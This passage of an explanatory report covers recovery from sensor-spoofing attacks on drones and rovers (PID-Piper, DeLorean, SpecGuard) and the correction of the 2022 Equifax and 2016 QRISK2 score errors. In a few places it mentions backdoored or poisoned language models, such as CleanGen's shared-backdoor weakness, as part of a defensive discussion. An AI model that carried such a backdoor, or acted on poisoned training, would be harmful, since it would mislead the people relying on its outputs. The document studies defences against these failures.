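The network and the PID controller both calculate a command about 400 times a second. Normally the motors follow the PID controller. PID-Piper keeps a running total of the difference between the two commands:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ + |*y*model − *y*PID| − *b*

Here *b* allows for ordinary disagreement. When the total exceeds a threshold, the motors follow the network instead of the PID controller, which keeps calculating in the background and regains control once the two commands agree again.

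For one of the drones, the threshold for sideways tilt was 18.5 degrees. Suppose *b* is 2 degrees and an attack makes the commands differ by 8 degrees. The total rises by 6 degrees at each step and passes the threshold at the fourth step, about 10 milliseconds after the attack begins. A steady difference of 1.5 degrees would never trigger a takeover, because it is smaller than *b*.

If the false readings affected both controllers equally, the difference between their outputs would stay small, the alarm would not go off, and the network would never take over. CleanGen has the same weakness when its two language models share a backdoor.

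PID-Piper can return control to the PID controller once the false signals stop, because the signals don't damage the controller. A poisoned model stays poisoned after the attacker has left, so an operator who switched to a standby model would have to keep using it until a rebuilt model was ready. The operator would also have to keep the standby model out of regular retraining, or the same poison could reach both models.

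### Results on six vehicles

Dash and colleagues tested PID-Piper on two real drones, a real rover and three simulated vehicles. They lacked the equipment to interfere with sensors physically, so they added errors to the readings in software. The attacks shifted the GPS position by more than 20 metres or the gyroscope angle by more than 20 degrees, sometimes while a drone was landing. They counted a mission as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

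The main comparison, in simulation, was between PID-Piper and software sensors, a method from *Software-based realtime recovery from sensor attacks on robotic vehicles* by Choi, Kate and colleagues. This method predicts what each sensor should measure and uses the prediction when the real sensor is under attack. The table shows results for 30 missions with attacks and 30 without.

| Method | Successful under attack | Crashed or stalled under attack | Needless takeovers without attack | Missions that failed as a result |
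| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID-Piper | 25 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Software sensors | 4 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Savior | 0 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Control Invariants | 0 | 26 | 7 | 7 |

PID-Piper's success rate was thus 83%, compared with 13% for software sensors. The comparison probably overstates PID-Piper's advantage somewhat. Savior and Control Invariants were designed only to detect attacks, and Dash and colleagues added the recovery step themselves. They also had to rebuild the software-sensor method because its code wasn't public. On the three real vehicles, PID-Piper succeeded in 87% of missions.

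The paper reports a 0% false-alarm rate for PID-Piper because it counts a needless takeover as a false alarm only if the mission fails. The network took over needlessly in one mission out of ten, but this did no harm because it flies almost as well as the PID controller. This suggests that a good standby model allows a more sensitive alarm.

Lower detection thresholds limit how far an attacker can push a vehicle off course by adding small errors over a long time. PID-Piper's thresholds of about 18 degrees kept such attacks from moving a simulated drone more than 10 metres, even over 5 kilometres. Savior, with a threshold of 60 degrees, allowed a deviation of about 70 metres.

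### When a clean model receives false inputs

PID-Piper's network can discount one faulty sensor because the others still measure the vehicle's motion correctly. When several sensors are under attack, it has too little correct information left. Pattabiraman (2022), one of PID-Piper's designers, acknowledged this limit in a presentation.

The same research group then developed DeLorean. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) compares it in simulation with PID-Piper and with a method that ignores every sensor after an alarm and relies only on earlier readings. The table gives the share of successful missions.

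| Types of sensor attacked | PID-Piper | Ignoring all sensors | DeLorean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

PID-Piper crashed in 64% of missions when two types of sensor were under attack and in every mission when three or more were. Its success rate against single-sensor attacks was 100% in these tests but 83% in the original paper, so success rates can be compared only within one set of tests.

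After an alarm, DeLorean identifies the attacked sensors by checking how much each measured quantity, such as height or speed, has changed from one moment to the next. If the change is well outside the normal range twice in a row, DeLorean stops using the sensor that measures it. It then estimates the missing values from earlier trusted readings and the commands sent since, while still using live readings from the other sensors.

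Suppose an attacker falsifies a drone's GPS. Four seconds ago, the last trusted reading put the drone 100 metres along its route, moving at 5 metres a second. If the commands haven't changed, it should now be at 120 metres, even if the GPS shows 150. DeLorean uses 120 metres for the position and still takes the height from the barometer. This kind of estimate gets less accurate over time. If an unexpected tailwind adds half a metre a second, the estimate is 2 metres behind after 4 seconds and 10 metres behind after 20.

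Live readings from the remaining sensors help considerably. In one real flight, attacks on the GPS and accelerometer began during take-off. The method that ignores all sensors made the drone climb to 18 metres when its target height was 10 metres. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its planned path.

DeLorean must choose which stored readings to trust, much as an operator chooses a clean snapshot. Slow GPS attacks went undetected for up to 15 to 18 seconds, so the system stores readings in periods of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. After an alarm, it discards the readings from the current period and uses those from the one before. In another test, an attacker who gradually increased the error stayed undetected past the first period and corrupted the stored readings. The drone had moved only 3.28 metres off course by then, and the recovery still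 succeeded.

### Training the standby controller for attacks

PID-Piper's network learns from flights without attacks. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) instead trained a controller by trial and error in a simulator while a second program learned to attack it. The training rewards the controller for following flight rules, such as keeping 5 metres away from obstacles and staying inside a permitted area. SpecGuard also uses DeLorean's reconstructed measurements.

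The tests were harder than the earlier ones, with obstacles on many routes and a requirement to finish within 5 metres of the destination. Under sudden attacks on a single sensor, SpecGuard succeeded in 92.1% of missions, while PID-Piper, DeLorean and three other methods succeeded in 37.5% to 46%. Under slow attacks, the rates were about 90% for SpecGuard and 40% for PID-Piper. More than 90% of PID-Piper's failed recoveries under sudden attacks ended in a collision, whereas SpecGuard had no collisions even when it missed its destination.

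Removing parts of SpecGuard shows how much a trained controller depends on its inputs. Without reconstructed measurements, SpecGuard failed to prevent 67.9% of the rule violations that the attacks were meant to cause, compared with 13.5% for the complete system. Reconstruction alone wasn't enough either, since only 45.8% of missions succeeded when the ordinary controller received the reconstructed measurements. Even the complete system failed to prevent 24% of violations when attackers falsified the GPS and gyroscope together.

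A group of drones can also correct a false position without relying on earlier readings. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) uses a few drones with trustworthy positions as anchors and calculates where the others are from the distances between drones. In a simulated swarm of eight vehicles, the recovered positions were off by 0.39 metres, compared with 10.1 metres for the spoofed satellite positions. This method also needs secure inputs, because an attacker who controls most of the anchors can defeat it.

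### What standby costs and how much delay it removes

PID-Piper increased the processing time of the real vehicles' control software by an average of 6.35%. Dash and colleagues estimate that this raises total power use by less than 1%. DeLorean's processing overhead averaged 7.5%, and SpecGuard's was 13.66% on a rover and 15.33% on a drone.

In return, the vehicle has a command ready as soon as the alarm sounds. If it instead had to load the network from storage, and this took two seconds, the controller would miss about 800 steps, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel 20 metres, twice PID-Piper's permitted error. The newly loaded network would also lack the recent inputs it uses to detect a sudden change, unless the vehicle had stored them separately. Retraining during an attack would take too long. SpecGuard's standby controller took about five hours to train, while the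 test missions lasted at most five minutes.

Keeping a clean model on standby removes the delay after an alarm but not the time needed to detect the attack. For a slow GPS attack, detection takes 15 to 18 seconds, which matters far more than the few milliseconds needed to switch models.

Dash and colleagues tested whether a well-prepared second controller should fly the whole time by comparing two versions of SpecGuard, one permanently in control and one on standby. The permanent version took about 20 hours to train because it also had to learn normal flight. Under attack, it broke slightly more rules than the standby version and took three times as long to bring the vehicle back to safe operation.

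An online prediction service that can hold requests for a few seconds may need only a snapshot that it can load quickly, rather than a clean model on standby. A second large model can also need far more memory than PID-Piper's small network. CleanGen, for example, doubles the memory requirement. Standby is most useful when a wrong answer causes immediate harm and the clean model needs few computing resources.

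### Commands that nobody can recall

A drone can't replace an old motor command the way a fraud service replaces an old score, because the command has already moved the drone. Suppose false readings have caused a drone to drift 15 metres to the right of its route. The correct command at the time was to fly straight ahead, but following it now would keep the drone 15 metres off its route. The controller has to calculate a new command that turns the drone left.

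Compensating for the error takes time. If the drone is 15 metres off its route and can move back at one metre a second, it needs 15 seconds to return. With only four seconds left before landing, it would finish 11 metres away and fail PID-Piper's test. Dash and colleagues say PID-Piper failed for this reason when attacks threw the vehicle far off course near the end of a mission. In the five failed missions, the vehicle finished an average of 14.5 metres from its destination.

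Even a successful recovery takes time and energy that later commands can't restore. DeLorean's missions took 2.4% longer when one type of sensor was under attack and 12.6% longer when all five were. On the real vehicles, recovery increased battery use by 14% to 22%. After a crash, compensation is no longer possible, but recalculating the old commands from reconstructed measurements could still help investigators find out when the vehicle first went wrong.

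## Wrong scores corrected after use: Equifax and QRISK2

The wrong credit scores that Equifax sold in 2022, and the wrong heart-risk scores that British doctors learned of in 2016, were accidental. Nobody had tampered with training data, and the scoring models were sound, but other software had given them the wrong inputs. This made the technical correction easier than it would be after data poisoning, because the operators could rerun the same models on the right inputs without looking for secure data or training a clean model. But lenders had already set interest rates and doctors had prescribed drugs based on the wrong scores.

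### A fixed date on Equifax's server

Equifax, one of the three large US credit agencies, keeps files on most American adults and sells credit scores calculated from them. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on one of its scoring servers. According to the *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax's settlement with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), some models then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system.

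In an invented example, a model counts payments that were at least 60 days late in the past two years, but the date it uses as today's is stuck at 1 January 2021. A borrower applies for a loan on 25 March 2022. A late payment from June 2019 should no longer count, but the model includes it because its two-year window starts in January 2019, so the score is too low. A late payment from June 2021 should count, but the model leaves it out because it falls after the fixed date, so the score is too high.

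| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 March 2022 | Wrong scores begin to go out |
| 22 March 2022 | Equifax starts to investigate |
| 6 April 2022 | Partial fix |
| 8 April 2022 | Full fix |
| Late May 2022 | Equifax is telling lenders |
| 24 June 2022 | Fannie Mae sets rules for affected mortgages |
| 17 January 2025 | The CFPB files its order |
| 28 December 2026 | Deadline for consumers' claims |

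The dates of the investigation and the two fixes come from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with Equifax. Equifax sent out wrong scores for 22 days, 17 of them after the investigation had begun. Withholding the affected scores from 22 March would have prevented most of the errors, though lenders would have had to work without those scores.

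In its public statement, Equifax (2022) gave 6 April as the date of the fix and didn't mention the two further days. A lender that searched its files using Equifax's dates could therefore have missed some wrong scores.

### How many people, and by how much

The published figures differ widely because they count different things. Lawyers for the consumers estimate that about 4 million people had wrong scores or related data sent to a third party, according to FOX 5 DC's *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement* (2026). The CFPB, drawing on Equifax's analysis, counts more than 600,000 people whose scores were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. On a page for consumers, Equifax counts fewer than 300,000 people whose scores shifted by 25 points or more, which probably includes scores that were too high.

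Counting only large shifts leaves out many people near a lender's cutoff. A letter from Senator Warren's office mentions a big bank where 18% of applicants had wrong scores, off by 8 points on average. With a cutoff of 640, a score 8 points too low would lead the lender to refuse anyone whose correct score is between 640 and 647. Like Dell's difference threshold, a count that starts at 10 points excludes these applicants.

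A large shift can also have no effect. Mortgage lenders commonly get a score from each of the three agencies and use the middle one. Suppose Equifax reported 712 instead of 737, and the other agencies reported 690 and 705. The middle score is 705 either way. If the others had reported 720 and 731, the error would have lowered the middle score from 731 to 720.

Some errors also affected other companies' scores, because Equifax sold them the underlying attributes, such as whether a borrower had ever been 60 days late, from which they calculated their own scores. Equifax could supply the right attributes afterwards, but only those companies could recompute their scores. Equifax estimated that about 51,000 people seeking credit in Pennsylvania had scores that were too low, but it left out "soft" inquiries, which don't appear on a consumer's report, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

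### From corrected score to informed lender

Equifax could recompute the scores. A 2022 analysis compared the scores Equifax had sent with simulated scores from the corrected system, according to the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), which would end a lawsuit by affected consumers. The simulated scores correspond to replacement predictions, and they avoid staleness because the model hadn't changed.

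Equifax took longer to tell people about the error than to fix it. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reported on 27 May, seven weeks after the full fix, that Equifax was informing lenders and that about 12% of scores might be affected. In August, Crabtree (2022), the head of Equifax's mortgage business, wrote to the firms that resell its credit reports to lenders. He offered detailed reports on request and a process for reimbursing lenders, and asked them for their own analysis of the effect on consumers.

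Equifax needed that analysis because it had the corrected scores but not the lenders' decisions. Each lender knew its cutoff, its interest rates and what it had offered each applicant. Finding out whether a particular decision would have been different required both the corrected score and the lender's information. Equifax's public claim that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision was therefore an estimate, based on what the company described as an initial analysis.

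Consumers were advised to contact the lender if they thought the error might have affected a decision, but few had any way of knowing whether it had. The information in their credit files was still correct, so someone who ordered a copy after being refused a loan would have found nothing wrong with it. The error was only in the score sent to the lender.

### Loans repriced, refusals left alone

In *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, explained how it would treat the affected loans. Lenders didn't have to reconsider their decisions because of the error alone. A loan whose original score met the minimum remained eligible for purchase even if the corrected score fell below it. Lenders that had relied on scores that were too high wouldn't have to buy back those loans solely because of Equifax's mistake.

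Fannie Mae did use the corrected score for pricing, recalculating a fee it charges lenders that depends partly on the borrower's credit score. For loans it had already bought that had gone through its automated underwriting system, Fannie Mae obtained the corrected scores from Equifax and sent lenders lists of the loans whose representative score had changed. If a lender didn't object within 45 days, Fannie Mae corrected the data and repriced the loan. For other loans, the lender had to obtain and submit the corrected score. The deadline was 31 March 2023 if Fannie Mae already owned the loan.

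The automatic procedure seems much more reliable than one that depends on thousands of lenders making requests. But it changed what the lender paid Fannie Mae, so a borrower benefited only if the lender passed the difference on. It also covered only existing loans, so people whose applications had failed because of a wrong score weren't on any of the lists.

Correcting the scores later could not undo the harm that delay did to these applicants. US mortgage rates rose during the spring of 2022. Suppose a family should have received a 30-year loan of $300,000 at 4.5% in March, was refused, and borrowed the same amount at 5.5% in June. Their monthly payment would be about $1,703 instead of $1,520. Even if a corrected score showed that they had qualified in March, a lender reconsidering them in June would quote June's rate.

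Some borrowers did get money back. According to *Equifax to pay New York $725,000 for inaccurate credit score reporting*, Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers for giving people the rates they should have had, and dozens did so. Equifax told Pennsylvania that it would accept reimbursement requests until the end of 2024. In *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*, Pennsylvania Attorney General Michelle Henry said she hoped the settlement would lead more lenders and insurers to adjust rates and refund overpayments. She evidently thought that, two years after the error, many had yet to do so despite Equifax's offer.

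### Penalties and equal shares

Pennsylvania's settlement brought the state $470,000 in penalties and $15,000 in costs. The CFPB's order of January 2025 imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covered years of failures in handling consumers' disputes. The order didn't require Equifax to compensate the people with wrong scores. It does require Equifax to review any system change likely to have a material effect on consumer files or reports before making it, and to monitor the results afterwards. Monitoring might have caught the fixed date within hours. The order has no similar requirement for how quickly Equifax must recompute scores and tell lenders after another such error, although the Bureau noted that consumers had no control over the speed of Equifax's response.

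Consumers may receive money directly from their lawsuit. Equifax denies breaking the law but has agreed to pay $100 million. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). A hearing on final approval is due on 22 January 2027, almost five years after the error.

ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' estimate of $95 to $280 for each valid claim. At $95, the fund could pay at most about 1.05 million people before legal fees. The estimate can therefore hold only if no more than about a quarter of the 4 million claim. Those who do nothing receive no payment and still lose the right to sue Equifax over the error.

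Everyone who claims gets an equal share, so a person whose score moved by one point with no consequences will receive as much as the family in the mortgage example. For that family, $280 would cover about six weeks of the extra payments. Equal shares are a very crude remedy for particular wrong decisions, but they are much cheaper to administer, because working out individual losses would mean obtaining every lender's decision and its reasons.

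### Corrections that came undone

The CFPB's findings on disputes concern ordinary errors in credit files, such as someone else's debt, but they also show how a correction can fail after the operator has made it. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month.

When Equifax removes a disputed item, it usually hides the item and keeps a trace of it, so that its systems can recognise the item if a lender or debt collector submits it again. In some cases it deleted the item completely, and nothing then prevented the error from returning. Even the trace worked only if certain details matched almost exactly, so a debt could reappear after a new collector bought it. This is a practical reason to mark a poisoned prediction as withdrawn instead of deleting it, as Dell's design proposes.

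Equifax's letters about the results were often unhelpful. Some included contradictory statements about whether a disputed item had proved accurate or had been deleted. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 people by letter that an investigation was still going on when it had finished. The letters also didn't show what an account looked like before the change. Under the order, Equifax must show the account before and after, describe clearly what changed, and have consultants test whether consumers understand the letters. An operator could use the same format to tell a bank about a replaced score.

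Cleaning up bad data can take much longer than fixing its cause. In March 2022, a second coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 consumer files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had created since the beginning of 2020.

### Seven years of heart-risk scores

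QRISK2 estimates a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. British general practitioners (GPs) use it to help decide whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. SystmOne, a records program made by the company TPP, included one version. The calculator worked, but the program sometimes gave it the wrong information.

A medical record stores diagnoses as codes, which SystmOne had to translate into answers to the calculator's questions. If it failed to recognise a code for diabetes, for example, the calculator would treat a diabetic patient as non-diabetic and the score would be too low. Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, that such mapping errors may have affected scores since 2009. The errors did not affect scores if the doctor had cleared the form and typed in the details by hand, or had used the calculator's separate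 online version.

TPP found the errors in April 2016. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical software in Britain, learned of them on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, as Management in Practice reported. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that TPP then switched off the calculator at the MHRA's direction and sent doctors to the online version. Doctors were warned about a month before the corrected scores were ready, whereas Equifax repaired its system first and was still telling lenders weeks later. Warning doctors early had little downside here because they had another way to get a sound score.

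By 9 June, the MHRA (2016) had confirmed that the fault was fixed. Some scores had been too high and others too low. The regulator described the overall risk to patients as low. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) put the number affected at up to 270,000. The overall risk could be low even with that many patients affected, because most of the errors were probably small, but a patient whose score was too low could still have gone without treatment and then had a heart attack.

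### A new score that doesn't correct the old one

TPP provided reports that recalculated patients' scores with the repaired calculator and sorted those who most needed attention into four groups. NHS England's clinical directors suggested an order for dealing with the groups.

| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No statins | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or a condition that calls for statins anyway |
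| 2 | No statins | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | Statins | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure without drugs for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

The groups depend on whether a score crossed a treatment threshold, not on the size of the shift. The average practice on SystmOne might have to review up to about 100 patients, which would take nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each.

The new scores weren't replacement predictions in the strict sense, because they used each patient's latest data instead of the data from the time of the original score. The difference between the two scores therefore has two parts:

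new score − original score = change in the patient since then + error in the original score

Suppose a woman scored 8% in 2011 and 13% in 2016. The error accounts for four of the five points if her correct score in 2011 was 12%, and for none of them if it was 8%, in which case her score rose because she is five years older. Her doctor sees only the 8% and the 13%, so can't tell how much of the rise came from the error.

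This doesn't affect treatment decisions now, for which NHS England told doctors to use the new score, but it matters a great deal to a patient who asks whether she should have had statins earlier. Even a correct score of 12% in 2011 would not have led to an offer of statins, because the threshold was 20% until 2014, when it fell to 10%. She would have missed about two years of treatment, not five. To establish that, someone would have to rerun the calculator on her record as it stood on each date.

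Sorting patients by their current treatment also hides some of the harm. A man may have gone without statins for years because of a low score before his doctor prescribed them for another reason. He wouldn't be in either of the first two groups. His current treatment may be right, so he doesn't urgently need a review, but the reports would omit the years he went without statins.

### What doctors and patients had to decide

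The hardest cases were in the third group, patients who were taking statins because of an original score of 10% or more and whose new score was below 10%. The original score could have been too high, in which case they never needed the drug. But statins lower cholesterol, which is one of the inputs, so treatment based on the original score could itself have lowered the new one.

NHS England advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew what their correct score would be without treatment. A patient could stay on statins or try stopping, with a new score every year and the option of starting again if it rose above 10%. Under this advice, a corrected score prompts a review of the decision but doesn't automatically reverse it. A bank reviewing old loans could have a similar problem, because a borrower who was charged too much interest may have missed payments because of it and have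 a worse score today.

Tracing the patients was easier than tracing Equifax's consumers. Each patient had an NHS number and a registered practice, and the doctor who had used the score was usually still treating them. If a patient had moved to a practice with different software, the national health-data body passed on the old and new scores. Patients didn't have to suspect an error or file a claim. NHS England wanted everyone with a seriously wrong score to be told, though for some this could wait until a convenient appointment.

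The last step was the weak point. The MHRA's statement and the NHS England letter date from before the practices could have finished their reviews, so neither gives the number of patients who started or stopped a drug, or the number who had fallen ill in the meantime. TPP agreed to look into the extra work for practices and consider compensating them for it. The NHS England letter doesn't mention compensation for patients.

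### Legal duties to correct and notify

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers dispute information in their files, and the credit reporting agency normally has 30 days to reinvestigate. That right was of little use in 2022, when Equifax's files were correct and only the scores were wrong. The CFPB relied instead on the Act's requirement that agencies follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, which Equifax had violated by releasing faulty code.

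The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to the repair that Dell describes, though it has applied only since 25 May 2018, too late for QRISK2. Article 16 gives people the right to have their inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. Under Article 19, the organisation must then tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A credit agency that corrected a score at a borrower's request would therefore have to notify the lender. But a borrower who doesn't know about the error won't request a correction. The accuracy principle in Article 5 partly fills this gap by requiring organisations to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data even if nobody has asked.

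The law is unsettled on when a prediction counts as inaccurate. The British Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading "as to any matter of fact", and a predicted 12% risk of a heart attack isn't false just because the patient stays healthy. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. For example, a wrong answer in an exam script isn't inaccurate data, because the script's purpose is to record what the candidate knew.

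Equifax's and QRISK2's scores would be fairly easy cases, because the software misread facts in the file and anyone with the right inputs can repeat the calculation. A poisoned model uses the correct facts but gives them weights that an attacker has distorted. The operator could argue that the result is a poor opinion rather than a wrong fact, especially as two clean models would also differ by a few points. The customer could answer that the score no longer measured ability to repay, as it was supposed to. *Nowak* seems to favour the customer, but that case was about an exam, not a prediction.

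The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. Article 15 requires systems classed as high-risk to be suitably accurate and robust, with measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and resolve attacks on the training data. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to repair, withdraw, disable or recall it at once, and to inform the organisations using it. The Act became law in 2024, after both incidents, and the duties for high-risk systems apply only after a transition period. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are classed as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud.

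Article 20 covers the system but not its past outputs, so a provider could replace a poisoned credit model and tell the banks about the change without recomputing any scores. A borrower would still need the GDPR to get an old score corrected, and the legal uncertainty over predictions matters most in such cases.

### Confidence in a corrected tool

After such an error, it is harder to establish whether people trust the tool again than whether it works. A GP told Pulse during the QRISK2 incident that he expected some patients to stop taking their statins and others to call to ask their real risk. He also thought doctors would lose confidence in a tool they had been told to use. This was one doctor's prediction, but the concern about patients stopping their statins was realistic enough that the MHRA told patients to keep taking their medicines. Announcing the correction harms any patient who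 stops taking a useful drug as a result, even if their original score was right.

Doctors had good reason to trust the repaired calculator. The regulator and the national health-data body had helped with the new code mappings, and anyone who doubted a score could enter the same details into the online version and compare the results. Lenders couldn't check an Equifax score this way, because the other agencies' scores are based on different files and can differ for legitimate reasons.

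In *QRISK3 calculator*, Ardens, a company that makes add-ons for GP systems, considers building QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, into practice records. It accepts that this would be convenient for doctors but cites the 2016 error, and the extra work it caused, as a reason for caution. The fault that worries Ardens was in the automatic link to the records, but that link also made it possible to find and rescore the affected patients.
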